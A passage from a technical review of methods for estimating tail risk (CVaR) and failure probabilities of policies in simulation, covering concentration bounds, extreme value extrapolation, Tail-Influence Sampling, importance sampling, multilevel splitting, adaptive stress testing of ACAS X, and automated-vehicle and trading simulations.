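Suppose that exactly 2% of policy A's simulated episodes crash and that no trip can return less than −90. The 95% bounds are then:

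| Episodes | ε | Standard error of CVaR | Lower bound on CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.9% | 8.9 | −90 |
| 10,000 | 1.2% | 2.8 | −54 |
| 100,000 | 0.39% | 0.9 | −38 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.12% | 0.3 | −32 |

The bound is much more cautious than the standard error because it has to hold for every possible distribution. Whatever the simulation produces, the bound equals x_min below about 600 episodes at the 5% level and up to about 15,000 episodes at the 1% level. An evaluator who knows more about the distribution can use a specialised bound, which can be far tighter. For example, if every trip returns either 10 or −90 and 1,000 episodes contain no crash, the 3/n rule gives a lower bound of 4 on CVaR, while the general bound is −67.

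Thomas and Learned-Miller's bound requires independent episodes from the same distribution. A thousand episodes that start from the same twenty recorded traffic scenes do not fully meet this requirement as a sample of traffic in general. For returns, the lower bound also requires a known worst possible return, but it does not depend on the best. The original paper contained a mistake on this point, which Thomas (2020) corrected in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata*. An earlier bound by Brown (2007) widens more slowly as α shrinks, in proportion to 1/√α instead of 1/α, but it needs a limit at both ends and a continuous distribution, which rules out policy A.

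If the worst possible return is unknown, an evaluator has to assume something else about the tail, because a finite sample cannot rule out an arbitrarily large loss too rare to appear in it. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) gives a one-sided bound for unbounded distributions whose tails shrink at least exponentially. For heavier tails, *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2020) assumes a limit on one of the distribution's moments and truncates extreme values before estimating.

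### Comparing two policies on common random numbers

Often the evaluator only wants to know which of two policies is safer. Running both with the same random seeds can greatly reduce the number of episodes needed. Both policies then face the same starting situations, weather and impatient drivers, so some of the random variation cancels out in the difference between their scores. Davar and colleagues use this method, called common random numbers, throughout their experiments to compare a policy with a slightly changed copy of itself.

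If a developer modifies policy A so that it avoids half of its crashes and causes no new ones, the true difference in 5% CVaR is 20 points. With 1,000 episodes per policy and separate seeds, the standard error of the estimated difference is 10.9 points. With common seeds, the difference comes only from the 1% of episodes in which the old version crashes and the new one doesn't, and the standard error falls to 6.3 points. Separate seeds would need three times as many episodes to reach the same standard error. If the modification avoided only a tenth of the crashes, separate seeds would need almost nineteen times as many episodes as common seeds.

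Suppose two policies are compared in an agent-based simulation using the same random numbers. If all agents draw from one stream and the new policy causes one extra draw, every later draw goes to a different agent or moment, and the two runs have little in common. Giving each agent its own stream, numbered by time step, prevents this. The runs will still drift apart once the other agents react to different behaviour, so using the same random numbers saves fewer episodes as episodes get longer and the policies less alike.

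The error calculation must also account for the matching. One form of bootstrap repeatedly resamples episode numbers at random, keeps both policies' returns for each chosen number together, and recomputes the difference. The spread of the results indicates the error. This method does not work when neither policy has failed, because resampling episodes without failures never produces a failure.

### Extrapolating from moderately bad episodes

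With 2,000 episodes and a tail level of 0.2%, the sample CVaR is an average of four returns. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with very large or very small values, offers a way to draw on a few hundred. For a wide class of distributions, losses beyond a high threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution, a curve with only two parameters. The peaks-over-threshold method fits this curve to moderately bad episodes and reads the far tail from it. With losses written as L = −G, the steps are:

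1. Choose a threshold u that more than a fraction α of the losses exceed.
2. For every loss above u, compute the excess Y = L − u.
3. Fit a scale σ and a shape ξ so that P(Y > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ) matches the excesses.
4. Insert the fitted values into the formula for CVaR:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(G) \approx -u - \frac{\sigma}{1-\xi}\left(1 + \frac{s^{\xi}-1}{\xi}\right), \qquad s = \frac{P(L>u)}{\alpha}$$

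For ξ = 0 the formula becomes −u − σ(1 + ln s). If ξ is negative, there is a largest possible loss. If ξ is positive, the probability of a large loss falls only slowly as its size increases. At ξ = 1 or above, the average loss is infinite and CVaR does not exist, so the method requires ξ < 1.

The CVaR estimate is sensitive to ξ. Suppose 10% of 2,000 losses exceed a threshold of 20, the scale σ is 5 and the shape ξ is 0.4. At the 0.2% level, s is 50 and CVaR is −107. CVaR would be −80 with a shape of 0.3 and −151 with a shape of 0.5. A maximum likelihood fit to the 200 excesses gives ξ a standard error of about 0.1, so all three shapes are plausible. The fitted σ partly offsets an error in ξ, but the uncertainty remains large.

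The choice of threshold also matters, because a low threshold may include excesses that reflect everyday variation rather than the tail, while a high one leaves few excesses to fit. Davar and colleagues choose it automatically by applying a goodness-of-fit test to twenty candidates between the 79th and 98th percentiles of the losses, and use the ordinary sample estimate if none is satisfactory. In *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026) prove that their version converges to the true CVaR if the excesses follow a generalised Pareto distribution exactly, but caution that passing the goodness-of-fit test does not establish that they do.

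Their version sets ξ and σ by matching the mean and variance of the excesses, which requires ξ < 1/2. The resulting formula is

$$\hat\xi = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\bar{Y}^2}{S^2}\right)$$

where Ȳ is the mean of the excesses and S² their variance. This can never reach 1/2, even if the data come from a distribution with a shape of 0.8. An evaluator who uses it on very heavy tails will tend to understate the risk and get no warning from the fitted value.

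Both groups tested the method by training policies with it. Davar and colleagues first used artificial losses drawn from generalised Pareto distributions with shapes of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. At each training step they drew 2,000 losses and estimated CVaR at the 0.2% level, so the sample estimate used four of them. Over 50 runs, the peaks-over-threshold version approached the best policy faster for all three shapes, and its lead was larger for heavier tails. Its CVaR estimates had clearly lower error only at a shape of 0.8. These conditions are ideal for the method because the losses came from the same type of distribution that it fits.

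In their other, more realistic test, a simulated bank sold an option and had to decide how much of one component of its risk to hedge. Davar and colleagues simulated a million price paths for each of several hedge ratios and found that a ratio of about 0.60 gave the lowest 0.1% CVaR, a loss of 40.37. With only 1,000 or 10,000 paths per training step, neither method reached this optimum, but the peaks-over-threshold version came closer than the sample estimate, especially with 1,000 paths, where the sample estimate depends on a single path. They measured the error of each CVaR estimate against the CVaR of the best policy, not the policy being trained at that moment, so the reported error reflects both estimation error and how far the current policy was from the best one.

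Pérez Mendoza and Godin extended the method to neural networks, again for hedging an option at the 0.1% level. They trained two networks that differed only in how they estimated CVaR. During training, the extreme-value version improved faster for about fifteen passes through the data, but after twenty the two had similar CVaRs. They then compared hedging losses on 100,000 ordinary price paths and on 3,000 extreme ones, drawn from the 0.1% of paths where the option paid out the most:

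| Hedging loss | Sample CVaR | Peaks over threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, ordinary paths | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| 95th percentile, ordinary paths | 6.23 | 6.11 |
| Mean, extreme paths | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| 95th percentile, extreme paths | 49.22 | 35.46 |

Negative losses are gains. The gap on extreme paths persisted when Pérez Mendoza and Godin varied the number of training paths between 50,000 and 400,000. They note that this gap does not imply an equal reduction in risk under the full market distribution. The two studies therefore provide some evidence that extrapolation helps in training, but neither directly measures how accurately it estimates the CVaR of a fixed policy. The extreme-path test also relies on the fact that the hedger's trades do not move the price in their market. This allowed them to define extreme paths without reference to either policy, which is harder when other agents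 react to the policy's actions.

Extrapolation also assumes that moderately bad and catastrophic episodes are of the same kind. A large market fall may well resemble a moderate one. But policy A's ordinary trips all return 10 and its crashes all return −90, so the size of its ordinary returns gives no information about crashes. A sample of trips without a crash contains no excesses to fit.

### Tail-Influence Sampling

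Bourigault and colleagues choose where in the episode to collect data, whereas the methods so far take complete episodes as given. Their method, Tail-Influence Sampling, requires a simulator that can start from any chosen state, take a given action and draw what happens next. Each such draw is called a query. The evaluator uses queries to estimate the outcome probabilities of every state–action pair, then computes the return distribution by working backwards from the end of the episode, as in the recursion described earlier. The data for each pair are reused at every time step where that pair can occur.

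The number of queries per pair should depend on how much the pair's uncertainty affects CVaR. Bourigault and colleagues illustrate this with a one-step problem in which one action returns 0 with probability 10% and 5/9 otherwise, and the others return 1/3 or 2/3 with equal probability. Every action has a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 1/36, and the policy picks each equally often. But the VaR at 10% is 1/3, and only the first action can return less than that, so further queries about the others barely improve the estimate.

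The method works as follows:

1. **Pilot.** The evaluator makes the same small number of queries for every pair, fits a provisional model, and computes its return distribution and VaR.
2. **Influence score.** For each pilot draw, the evaluator calculates how far CVaR would shift if that outcome became slightly more likely, adding up the effects at every step where the pair can occur. The standard deviation of these shifts is the pair's influence, σ_g.
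3. **Allocation.** Each pair receives a share of the remaining budget in proportion to its influence, plus a small equal share as insurance.
4. **Fresh queries.** The evaluator makes the new queries, discards the pilot data, fits the model again and computes CVaR from it.

The allocation rule follows from a formula for the mean squared error, the average squared distance between the estimate and the true value. With N queries in total and a share w_g for pair g,

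$$\text{MSE} \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_g \frac{\sigma_g^2}{w_g}$$

which is lowest when the shares are proportional to σ_g. For two pairs with influences of 1 and 3, an equal split gives 20/N and the best split, one quarter and three quarters, gives 16/N. If only one of ten pairs has any influence, an equal split has ten times the error of the best one.

Bourigault and colleagues compared the methods on small problems with a known exact CVaR. One was CliffWalking, a standard test problem in which a policy walks along a cliff edge on a slippery grid, and each fall loses 100 points and returns it to the start. The test used 20 steps per episode, a 10% tail and 400 queries for each of 149 pairs. Tail-Influence Sampling had a 41% lower mean squared error than allocating queries by how often the policy visits each pair, and a 76% lower one than running complete episodes with the same number of simulated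 steps. The typical error was about 4 points for Tail-Influence Sampling and 9 for complete episodes, on a CVaR of −813. Both are accurate enough for most purposes, so the gain matters mainly when simulation takes a lot of computation. Most of the gain came from reusing each pair's data at many time steps.

The inventory experiments simulated a shop that reorders stock while its supply occasionally fails. Bourigault and colleagues fixed 18 cases in advance by combining three disruption probabilities, three loss sizes and two ordering policies. At the largest budget, Tail-Influence Sampling had a lower error than visit-based allocation and complete episodes in all 18 cases, and a lower error than allocation by influence on the mean in 17. Its median error was 0.61 times that of an equal split. For complete episodes, which use eight simulated steps for each return, the median error was 2.56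 times that of an equal split.

The results for language models were less clear-cut. In these workflows, a model answers a question and then reviews its answer several times, and the state is the current answer and the model's stated confidence. The test used 50 multiple-choice questions with six calls each. For two of the six models, the basic method had 1.4 and 1.8 times the error of an equal split because its pilots had missed rare but important responses. Bourigault and colleagues therefore introduced an anchored version, which averages the influence-based shares with visit-based ones. Its error was less than a tenth of an equal split's, and it was the most accurate method for five of the six models.

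The anchored design was fixed before it was tested on 50 new questions about financial reports. With three calls per question and larger budgets, it beat complete episodes for one model but not for another, whose answers hardly varied. Allocation by influence on the mean did as well or better in this test, as expected given that CVaR follows the mean when failures are rare. All these experiments drew from stored distributions of model responses, so they measure sampling error but not the cost of calling a live model.

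Tail-Influence Sampling did worst in a variant of the one-step problem. Bourigault and colleagues gave all ten actions the same reward distribution, with a 1% chance of returning 0, and kept the policy's overall return distribution unchanged. An equal split of queries is then the best allocation, and Tail-Influence Sampling had 5.4 times its error with 100 queries per action and 4.3 times with 400. The pilot used 40% of the smaller budget, and each action had a 67% chance of producing no zeros in its 40 pilot draws. The method then treated that action as harmless and gave it few further queries. When one action produced all the zeros, the method's error was only 0.22 and 0.16 times that of an equal split. The overall return distribution is the same in both cases, so an evaluator cannot tell from a list of complete episodes which one applies.

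The method is hard to use with many interacting agents because it needs queries for every state–action pair that it keeps. Twenty drivers, each with 100 possible combinations of position and speed, have 10⁴⁰ joint states. The same joint state also rarely occurs twice, so there is little benefit from reusing data. A restart must reproduce whatever each agent remembers, such as how long a driver has been stuck behind a lorry or what a simulated customer has already said. The review workflows avoid this problem because each prompt contains only the question, the current answer and the confidence. Reducing a traffic scene to a similarly short description would make the calculation feasible, but the CVaR would be wrong if the description left out something that affects how the other drivers behave.

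## Search experiments: making rare failures happen and estimating their probability

Testers can avoid simulating millions of uneventful episodes by changing the simulation so that failures happen more often. For example, they can make simulated pedestrians step into the road more readily or simulated pilots turn the wrong way. The resulting failures are useful in several ways, but testers can use them to measure risk only if they correct for the changes.

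### Three tasks

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguish three tasks. Let x be everything random in an episode, such as the other drivers' choices and the sensor noise, and let p(x) be its probability in ordinary operation.

| Task | What it looks for |
|---|---|
| Falsification | Any x that makes the policy fail |
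| Most-likely-failure analysis | The failing x with the highest p(x) |
| Failure probability estimation | The sum of p(x) over every failing x |

A policy's risk of failure is the sum of the probabilities of all the ways it can fail, so the probability of its most likely failure is not enough to measure it. Suppose policy D can fail in just one way, with a probability of 1 in 1,000, while policy E can fail in 10,000 ways, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000. D's most likely failure is a hundred times as probable as E's, but D fails in 0.1% of episodes and E in 10%.

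The number of failures that falsification finds depends on how long and how well the tester searches, so it does not measure risk either. A search that finds no failures doesn't support the 3/n bound, which requires episodes drawn with their ordinary probabilities. But for a developer who wants to fix a policy, a crash that can be replayed is often more useful than an accurate crash rate.

### Importance sampling

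Importance sampling estimates the probability of failure from a simulation in which failures are too common. The evaluator chooses a second distribution q, called the proposal, and draws episodes from it instead of from p. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the failure probability unchanged:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \sum_{x\ \text{fails}} p(x) = \sum_{x\ \text{fails}} q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = E_q\big[w(x)\,\mathbb{1}_{\text{fail}}(x)\big], \qquad w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

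The estimate is therefore the total weight of the failed episodes divided by the number of episodes run. For the estimate to be unbiased, the proposal must give a positive probability to every failure that can occur in ordinary operation (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024, *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*).

Policy A crashes in 2% of ordinary episodes. Suppose the evaluator alters the traffic so that every kind of crash becomes 25 times as likely and the policy crashes in half of the episodes. Each crash then has a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04, so 50 crashes in 100 episodes give an estimate of 50 × 0.04/100 = 2%. An ordinary episode contributes 1 with probability 2% and otherwise 0, so its variance is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. An altered episode contributes 0.04 or 0 with equal probability, so its variance is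 0.04² × 0.25 = 0.0004. The variance per episode falls 49-fold, so 100 altered episodes estimate the crash rate as precisely as 4,900 ordinary ones.

If every simulated trip crashed, each weight would be 0.02 and a single episode would give the exact crash probability. But calculating that weight requires already knowing the crash probability.

The same weights work for CVaR. To find the VaR, the evaluator sorts the episodes from worst to best and adds up their weights, each divided by n, until the total reaches α. Writing v for the VaR, since q now means the proposal,

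$$\widehat{\text{CVaR}}_\alpha = v - \frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \max(v - G_i,\, 0)$$

For policy A, v is 10 and a crash falls short of it by 100, so each crash adds 0.04 × 100 = 4 to the sum. Half of the episodes crash, so the average is 2 and the CVaR is 10 − 2/0.05 = −30. With 100 episodes, the standard error is 4 points instead of 28.

A proposal that suits one measure may not suit another. A scratched bumper counts as much as a fatal crash when estimating the failure probability, whereas the ideal proposal for CVaR favours episodes in proportion to how far their returns fall below the VaR. A proposal that improves the estimate of the failure probability can also make the estimate of the mean return worse. If policy A crashes in 90% of the altered episodes, the variance of the estimated crash probability is 441 times lower than in ordinary simulation. But each of the few ordinary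 trips has a weight of 9.8, so the variance of the directly weighted mean return is 4.6 times higher.

### Weights over long episodes and many agents

In a traffic simulation, the evaluator usually changes how likely the other drivers are to make certain choices at each step. Everything else, such as the physics and the evaluated policy, is the same under p and q and cancels out of the weight. Delecki and colleagues write what remains as a product over the T steps of an episode:

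$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{p(x_t \mid s_t)}{q(x_t \mid s_t)}$$

If several agents choose independently, an episode's weight is a product with one factor per agent per step, so small changes in probability compound quickly. Suppose a simulated driver brakes hard for no reason with a probability of 1% per step, and the evaluator raises this to 2%. As a rule of thumb, n weighted episodes are worth as many unweighted ones as n divided by the average squared weight. Over 200 steps, that average is 2.8 for one driver, which is tolerable, but about 700 million for twenty drivers. Nearly every episode then has a negligible weight, and a handful determine the estimate.

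If the evaluator alters only one driver, and only for the 20 steps in which its braking could matter, the average squared weight is 1.1. This is why an evaluator would use a state-dependent proposal, which changes a choice only in situations where the change brings a failure closer. A person or an algorithm still has to identify those situations.

### Adaptive proposals and the failures they miss

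Adaptive methods learn the proposal from the simulation. *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard one, the cross-entropy method. This method draws a batch of samples, keeps the fixed share that came closest to failing, fits a new proposal to those samples, and repeats until the batches contain failures.

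Delecki and colleagues instead train two small neural networks that take the current state and give the mean and spread of the next disturbance. Their algorithm works like this:

1. Train the networks to imitate the ordinary disturbances.
2. Simulate a batch of episodes from the current proposal and store each result with its weight.
3. Compare each new episode with one from a retained set. The new one replaces the old with a probability that depends on both weights and on how close each episode came to failing.
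4. Refit the networks to the retained set, and return to step 2.
5. After the last round, compute the failure probability from all the stored episodes.

They tested this on four systems, with 50,000 episodes per trial and ten trials per method, and took the correct answers from ten million ordinary episodes. The table gives the average relative error of the estimated failure probability and its spread across trials:

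| System | Failures per 100,000 | Ordinary simulation | Cross-entropy | State-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2.0 | −39% ± 99 | −54% ± 5 | −4% ± 6 |
| Car at a crosswalk | 5.9 | +15% ± 36 | −22% ± 11 | −2% ± 13 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.2 | +30% ± 55 | −18% ± 50 | −5% ± 27 |
| F-16 ground avoidance | 6.6 | +39% ± 88 | +63% ± 175 | +6% ± 10 |

Ordinary simulation did badly because a trial contained only one to three failures on average. The state-dependent method may be better than the table shows, because the reference value for the pendulum was estimated from about 196 failures and is uncertain by about 7%.

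The most worrying entry is the cross-entropy result for the pendulum. The pendulum can fall left or right, but the learned proposal pushed it in only one direction, so the estimate missed about half of the failure probability. It did so consistently, so the spread is only 5 points and doesn't reveal the error. Ordinary simulation had a far larger spread, which at least showed that its estimates were uncertain.

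A hypothetical example shows how an unbiased method can do this. Suppose half of policy A's crashes involve cars that cut in and half involve pedestrians, so each kind has a probability of 1%. The proposal makes cut-in crashes common but produces a pedestrian crash only once in 100,000 episodes. A pedestrian crash then has a weight of 0.01/0.00001 = 1,000. In 99% of tests with 1,000 episodes, no pedestrian crash occurs, and the estimate is close to 1% with a small error bar. In nearly all the other tests, one pedestrian crash adds 1,000/1,000 = 1 to the estimate, raising it to about 101%. The average over many tests is the correct 2%, but an evaluator runs only one test and will usually get about half that.

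The usual check, that the weights average 1, would not reveal the problem here, because the missing crashes account for only 1% of the total. Drawing some episodes from the ordinary simulation is a better safeguard. If one episode in five is ordinary and the weights are calculated for the whole mixture, no weight can exceed 5. A test with 1,000 episodes then includes 200 ordinary ones, with two pedestrian crashes on average. This safeguard is much weaker against failures that occur once in a million episodes.

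Kruse and colleagues used a normalising flow, a model that converts a complicated distribution of simulation outcomes into a simple bell-shaped one, and ran the cross-entropy method in the converted space. For a simulated racing car, this reduced the error in the estimated failure probability from −95.7% to −4.0%. For a wheeled robot, the error went from −92.4% to +46.2%. For an F-16 pulling out of a dive, the cross-entropy method without the flow had an error of −100.0% with a spread of 0.0, so its estimate was practically zero in every trial. The flow improved the error to −61.1%, still with a spread of only 0.1 points.

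These failures were not very rare. The F-16 failed in 0.43% of ordinary simulations, and Kruse and colleagues trained its flow on a million of them. Counting the roughly 4,300 failures among them would have given the failure probability to within about 1.5% of its value. The experiments are therefore better evidence about missed failures than about saving simulation time.

### Multilevel splitting

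Splitting leaves every agent's behaviour as it is and copies the promising episodes instead. The evaluator needs a measure of how close an episode has come to failure, such as the smallest gap between the policy's car and any other, and a series of levels, for example 10 metres, 5 metres, 2 metres and contact. The procedure is:

1. Simulate 1,000 episodes and save the full state of each at the moment its gap first drops to 10 metres.
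2. Start 1,000 new episodes from randomly chosen saved states, with fresh random draws, and save those that reach 5 metres.
3. Continue in the same way through the remaining levels.
4. Multiply the shares of episodes that reached the next level at each stage.

If a tenth of the episodes succeed at each stage, the estimate is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. Under ideal conditions, where the chance of going further is the same from every saved state, the estimate's relative error is about 19%. Ordinary simulation would need about 280,000 complete episodes for the same precision, compared with 4,000 partial ones here. The stage in which an episode ends also determines its weight in estimating CVaR. Episodes that end in the first stage count in full, those that end in the second count a tenth as much, and so on.

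Splitting doesn't require the probability of each driver's choice, which helps when a complicated program controls the drivers. But as with Tail-Influence Sampling, the simulator must be able to restore the agents' memories, and it must still have some randomness after the restart. If all the agents are deterministic, every copy of an episode ends the same way. Splitting can also miss sudden failures. If a child runs out from behind a parked van, the car may not have been close to anything until a moment before the collision, so the early levels tend to discard the trips on which this could happen.

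### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. The search is itself a reinforcement learning problem, in which the learner controls the disturbances, such as the pilots' manoeuvres, and receives a reward when the system under test fails. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, proposed the method in 2015. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give a fuller account, with this reward:

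| Moment | Reward |
|---|---|
| Every step before the end | log p(x_t given s_t) |
| End of an episode with a failure | A fixed bonus |
| End of an episode without a failure | Minus the miss distance |

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the most probable failing episode has the highest total of all failing episodes. If one failing path has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and another 10⁻⁹, their totals differ by 6.9. The bonus must be large enough that any failure has a higher total than a safe episode. The miss distance, such as the smallest distance between two aircraft, guides the search before it has found a failure. The original formulation gave every safe episode minus infinity, and Lee and colleagues point out that this reduces the search to little more than random sampling.

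Every failure receives the same bonus, so the search does not favor severe ones. An evaluator looking for the worst returns would have to define failure as a return below some threshold, and would still get an example of such a return rather than an estimate of CVaR.

The software that Lee and colleagues tested did not reveal its internal state. Their solution was to let the learner choose the seed of the random number generator at each step. The same seeds always produce the same episode, so the program can return to any earlier moment by replaying the seeds that led there. To choose the seeds, they used Monte Carlo tree search, which repeats four operations:

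1. Follow a branch of seeds that has earned high rewards, with a bonus for branches it has seldom tried.
2. Add a new seed at the end of the branch.
3. Complete the episode with random seeds.
4. Use the total reward to update the estimated value of every seed on the branch.

### Stress tests of ACAS X

Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The simulated pilots flew according to a statistical model of radar recordings. They obeyed the first instruction after five seconds and later ones after three. The search could choose any manoeuvre that the model allowed.

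The search found a near collision in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters between three. These figures are success rates of the search, because Lee and colleagues chose starting positions that were likely to lead to a conflict, and each search kept the best of 1,000 or 2,000 simulated episodes. The likelihoods they report, such as 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for one two-aircraft encounter, are probability densities, which help to compare paths under the same model but do not give the probability of a collision.

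The individual failures were more informative. In one three-aircraft encounter, the system instructed all the aircraft to climb at the same rate, so they drew closer without gaining any vertical separation. This happened because the aircraft coordinated in pairs and could each receive conflicting messages from the other two. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

Other failures depended on implausible pilot behaviour. Some simulated pilots flew sharply against an instruction before obeying it, and others suddenly climbed or dived towards an aircraft that was about to pass. Lee and colleagues consider the sudden climbs and dives even rarer in reality than in the model, because ACAS X warns pilots about nearby traffic before it gives any instruction, and the simulated pilots did not react to these warnings. A search for failures tends to find such gaps in a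 simulated agent's behaviour, so someone who knows the field has to judge whether each failure could really occur.

Lee and colleagues also compared tree search with plain Monte Carlo simulation, giving both the same computing time on 100 two-aircraft encounters. Tree search found more near collisions as the time increased, while plain simulation found none at any of the time limits tried. This comparison tested how well each method finds failures, so it does not show that tree search is better for measuring risk. With enough episodes, plain simulation estimates the failure probability directly, whereas tree search would need further calculation to do so.

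A differential version looks for situations in which one system fails and another does not. It runs two simulators side by side with the same seeds, much like a comparison on common random numbers. The reward favours a failure in one simulator and a wide miss in the other, along with likely paths in both. Lee and colleagues used it to compare a later ACAS X prototype with TCAS, the older system that ACAS X was to replace. They searched 2,700 two-aircraft encounters in each direction and kept the ten best paths from each:

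| Search | Failing paths | Starting situations |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X fails, TCAS does not | 28 of 27,000 | 10 of 2,700 |
| TCAS fails, ACAS X does not | 39 of 27,000 | 22 of 2,700 |

The second column is probably the fairer comparison, since several of the ten paths from one encounter can be variants of the same failure. Neither column measures how much safer ACAS X is than TCAS. In a set of about six million ordinary simulated encounters, ACAS X's near-collision probability was about 20% lower than TCAS's, and in a smaller set it was 54% lower.

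The search also revealed a trade-off that is not visible in such totals. ACAS X often warns later than TCAS. This avoids many unnecessary alerts, but in some encounters where an aircraft was climbing or descending very fast, the later warning left too little time.

### Dense reinforcement learning for vehicle testing

In 2023 Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues published a study in *Nature* that combined a learned adversary with importance sampling to test automated cars. Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) explains that training on ordinary traffic provides almost no information about crashes, because nearly every mile is uneventful. The researchers therefore removed the uneventful stretches, kept the dangerous moments, such as a driver running a red light, and trained the neural networks that control the background vehicles on the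 remaining data. The method is called dense reinforcement learning because dangerous moments are more concentrated in this data.

In the test-track part, a real car drove on an empty track while its software responded to simulated vehicles, so collisions with them damaged nothing. The researchers ran these tests on an urban track at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility in Ann Arbor, and on a highway track in nearby Ypsilanti.

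Michigan Engineering reports the speed-up as a 99.99% reduction in test miles (a factor of 10,000), a 1,000-fold reduction in time and cost, and an acceleration by "thousands of times". No single factor can apply to every car, because the possible speed-up over ordinary simulation is larger for cars that crash less often.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, explain how this approach is meant to keep the crash rate unbiased. They first build a naturalistic environment, in which simulated road users behave like recorded ones and make dangerous manoeuvres just as rarely. An adversarial version of this environment makes those manoeuvres more frequent, and importance sampling weights the results to correct for the difference. The weighted results estimate the crash rate in the naturalistic environment,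 so any error in that environment also affects the estimate.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, applied the method to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. They estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles in simulated urban traffic, about a thousand times the human rate of 3.00 per million miles. At Autoware's rate, ordinary simulation would produce 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles, so the result is useful information about Autoware but a mild test of the sampling method. The method is needed most for cars that crash about as rarely as people do, for which ordinary simulation would take about 33 million miles to produce 100 crashes. The estimate counts crashes per mile regardless of severity, so it does not provide a CVaR.

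The same study also tested Autoware on a separate set of 14 driving tasks, and it passed 6. It hit a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk in 79% of cases and another vehicle during an unprotected left turn in 2.6%. Liu and colleagues deliberately chose more of the difficult cases and did not weight the results to correct for this, so the percentages do not estimate how often Autoware would have such collisions on the road. The tests are a form of falsification, because a single collision was enough to fail a task.

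To check the naturalistic environment, Liu and colleagues compared its crash rate without Autoware, 2.93 per million miles, with the recorded human rate of 3.00. The mix of crash types was also similar to that in Ann Arbor. This agreement is evidence that the environment realistically simulates human drivers interacting with each other, but it doesn't show whether the simulated drivers react realistically to a car that behaves differently from a human-driven one. Autoware, for example, sometimes stopped unexpectedly in roundabouts, a fault that the tests uncovered and its developers then fixed. How often such a stop causes a crash depends on how the drivers behind react.

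## Simulation-only comparisons: trading and public policy

Recorded crash rates offer at least a partial check on simulated drivers, but traders and governments have less real-world evidence to check their simulations against. A bank cannot sell the same block of shares twice to see what another strategy would have cost, and a government cannot repeat an epidemic with a later lockdown. Researchers in both fields therefore often train and compare policies entirely inside an agent-based model. Only some of them measure tail risk, and not all of those measure it for the same outcome.

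### Order books and price impact

A stock exchange keeps an order book for each stock, which lists the prices at which traders offer to buy or sell and the number of shares at each price. Suppose the offers to buy are 300 shares at 10.00, 300 at 9.99, 400 at 9.98 and 1,000 at 9.95. A policy that sells 1,000 shares at once uses up the first three offers and receives 9,989. The best remaining offer is 9.95, so if the policy immediately sells another 1,000 shares, it receives 9,950, for a total of 19,939.

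A replay of recorded prices misses most of this. In the simplest replay, the policy sells everything at the recorded price of 10.00 and receives 20,000. A more careful replay uses the recorded order book and gets the first sale right. But the next book was recorded without that sale, so the offers to buy at 10.00 are back and the second sale also brings in 9,989. Relative to a price of 10.00, selling costs 0 in the first replay, 22 in the second and 61 in the real order book.

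In a simulated order book, the price at the second sale depends on how the other agents react to the first. Dealers may post new offers to buy, and the price recovers. Alternatively, traders who follow trends may see the price at 9.95 and start selling too, while dealers who fear a further fall withdraw their offers. The second case matters most for the tail, because the policy then has to sell into a fall that its own order started. A replay contains no such episodes, however many days of data it covers.

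Many studies use ABIDES, an open-source simulator with an order book, message delays and interacting traders. Hafsi and Vittori (2024), in *Optimal Execution with Reinforcement Learning in a Multi-Agent Market Simulator*, used it to avoid the limits of historical data. They trained a policy to buy or sell a given amount of stock within a fixed time, and report that it outperforms standard strategies. Karpe, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in a Realistic Limit Order Book Market Simulation*, trained a policy for the same task. In some scenarios it settled on the simple, well-known strategy of spreading trades evenly over time. *ABIDES-MARL* (2025) is a newer environment for this task with endogenous liquidity, meaning that the simulated agents themselves supply the offers. These results don't show how two strategies compare in their worst episodes.

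### Tail-Safe: a hedging policy trained on CVaR

*Tail-Safe Hedging* (Zhang, 2025) examines tail risk for a policy that manages the risk of a book of derivatives by trading instruments tied to the S&P 500 share index and to the VIX, an index of the volatility that option prices imply for the next 30 days. The return is the final profit after trading costs, so only the hedger's own losses count. A neural network trained to improve CVaR proposes each trade. A safety layer then replaces it with the closest trade that respects limits such as those on leverage and on how fast the position may change. Training begins at a permissive tail level, such as 10%, and tightens it towards a target such as 2.5%.

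Zhang compared the full system with the safety layer alone on the same scenarios. The worst 1–3% of outcomes improved, while the middle of the distribution stayed about the same. In a second comparison, Zhang kept the safety layer but trained the network on the mean instead of CVaR. Expected shortfall got worse, and the effects on the mean and risk-adjusted profit were mixed. Both comparisons suggest that tail outcomes distinguish policies more clearly than the mean does.

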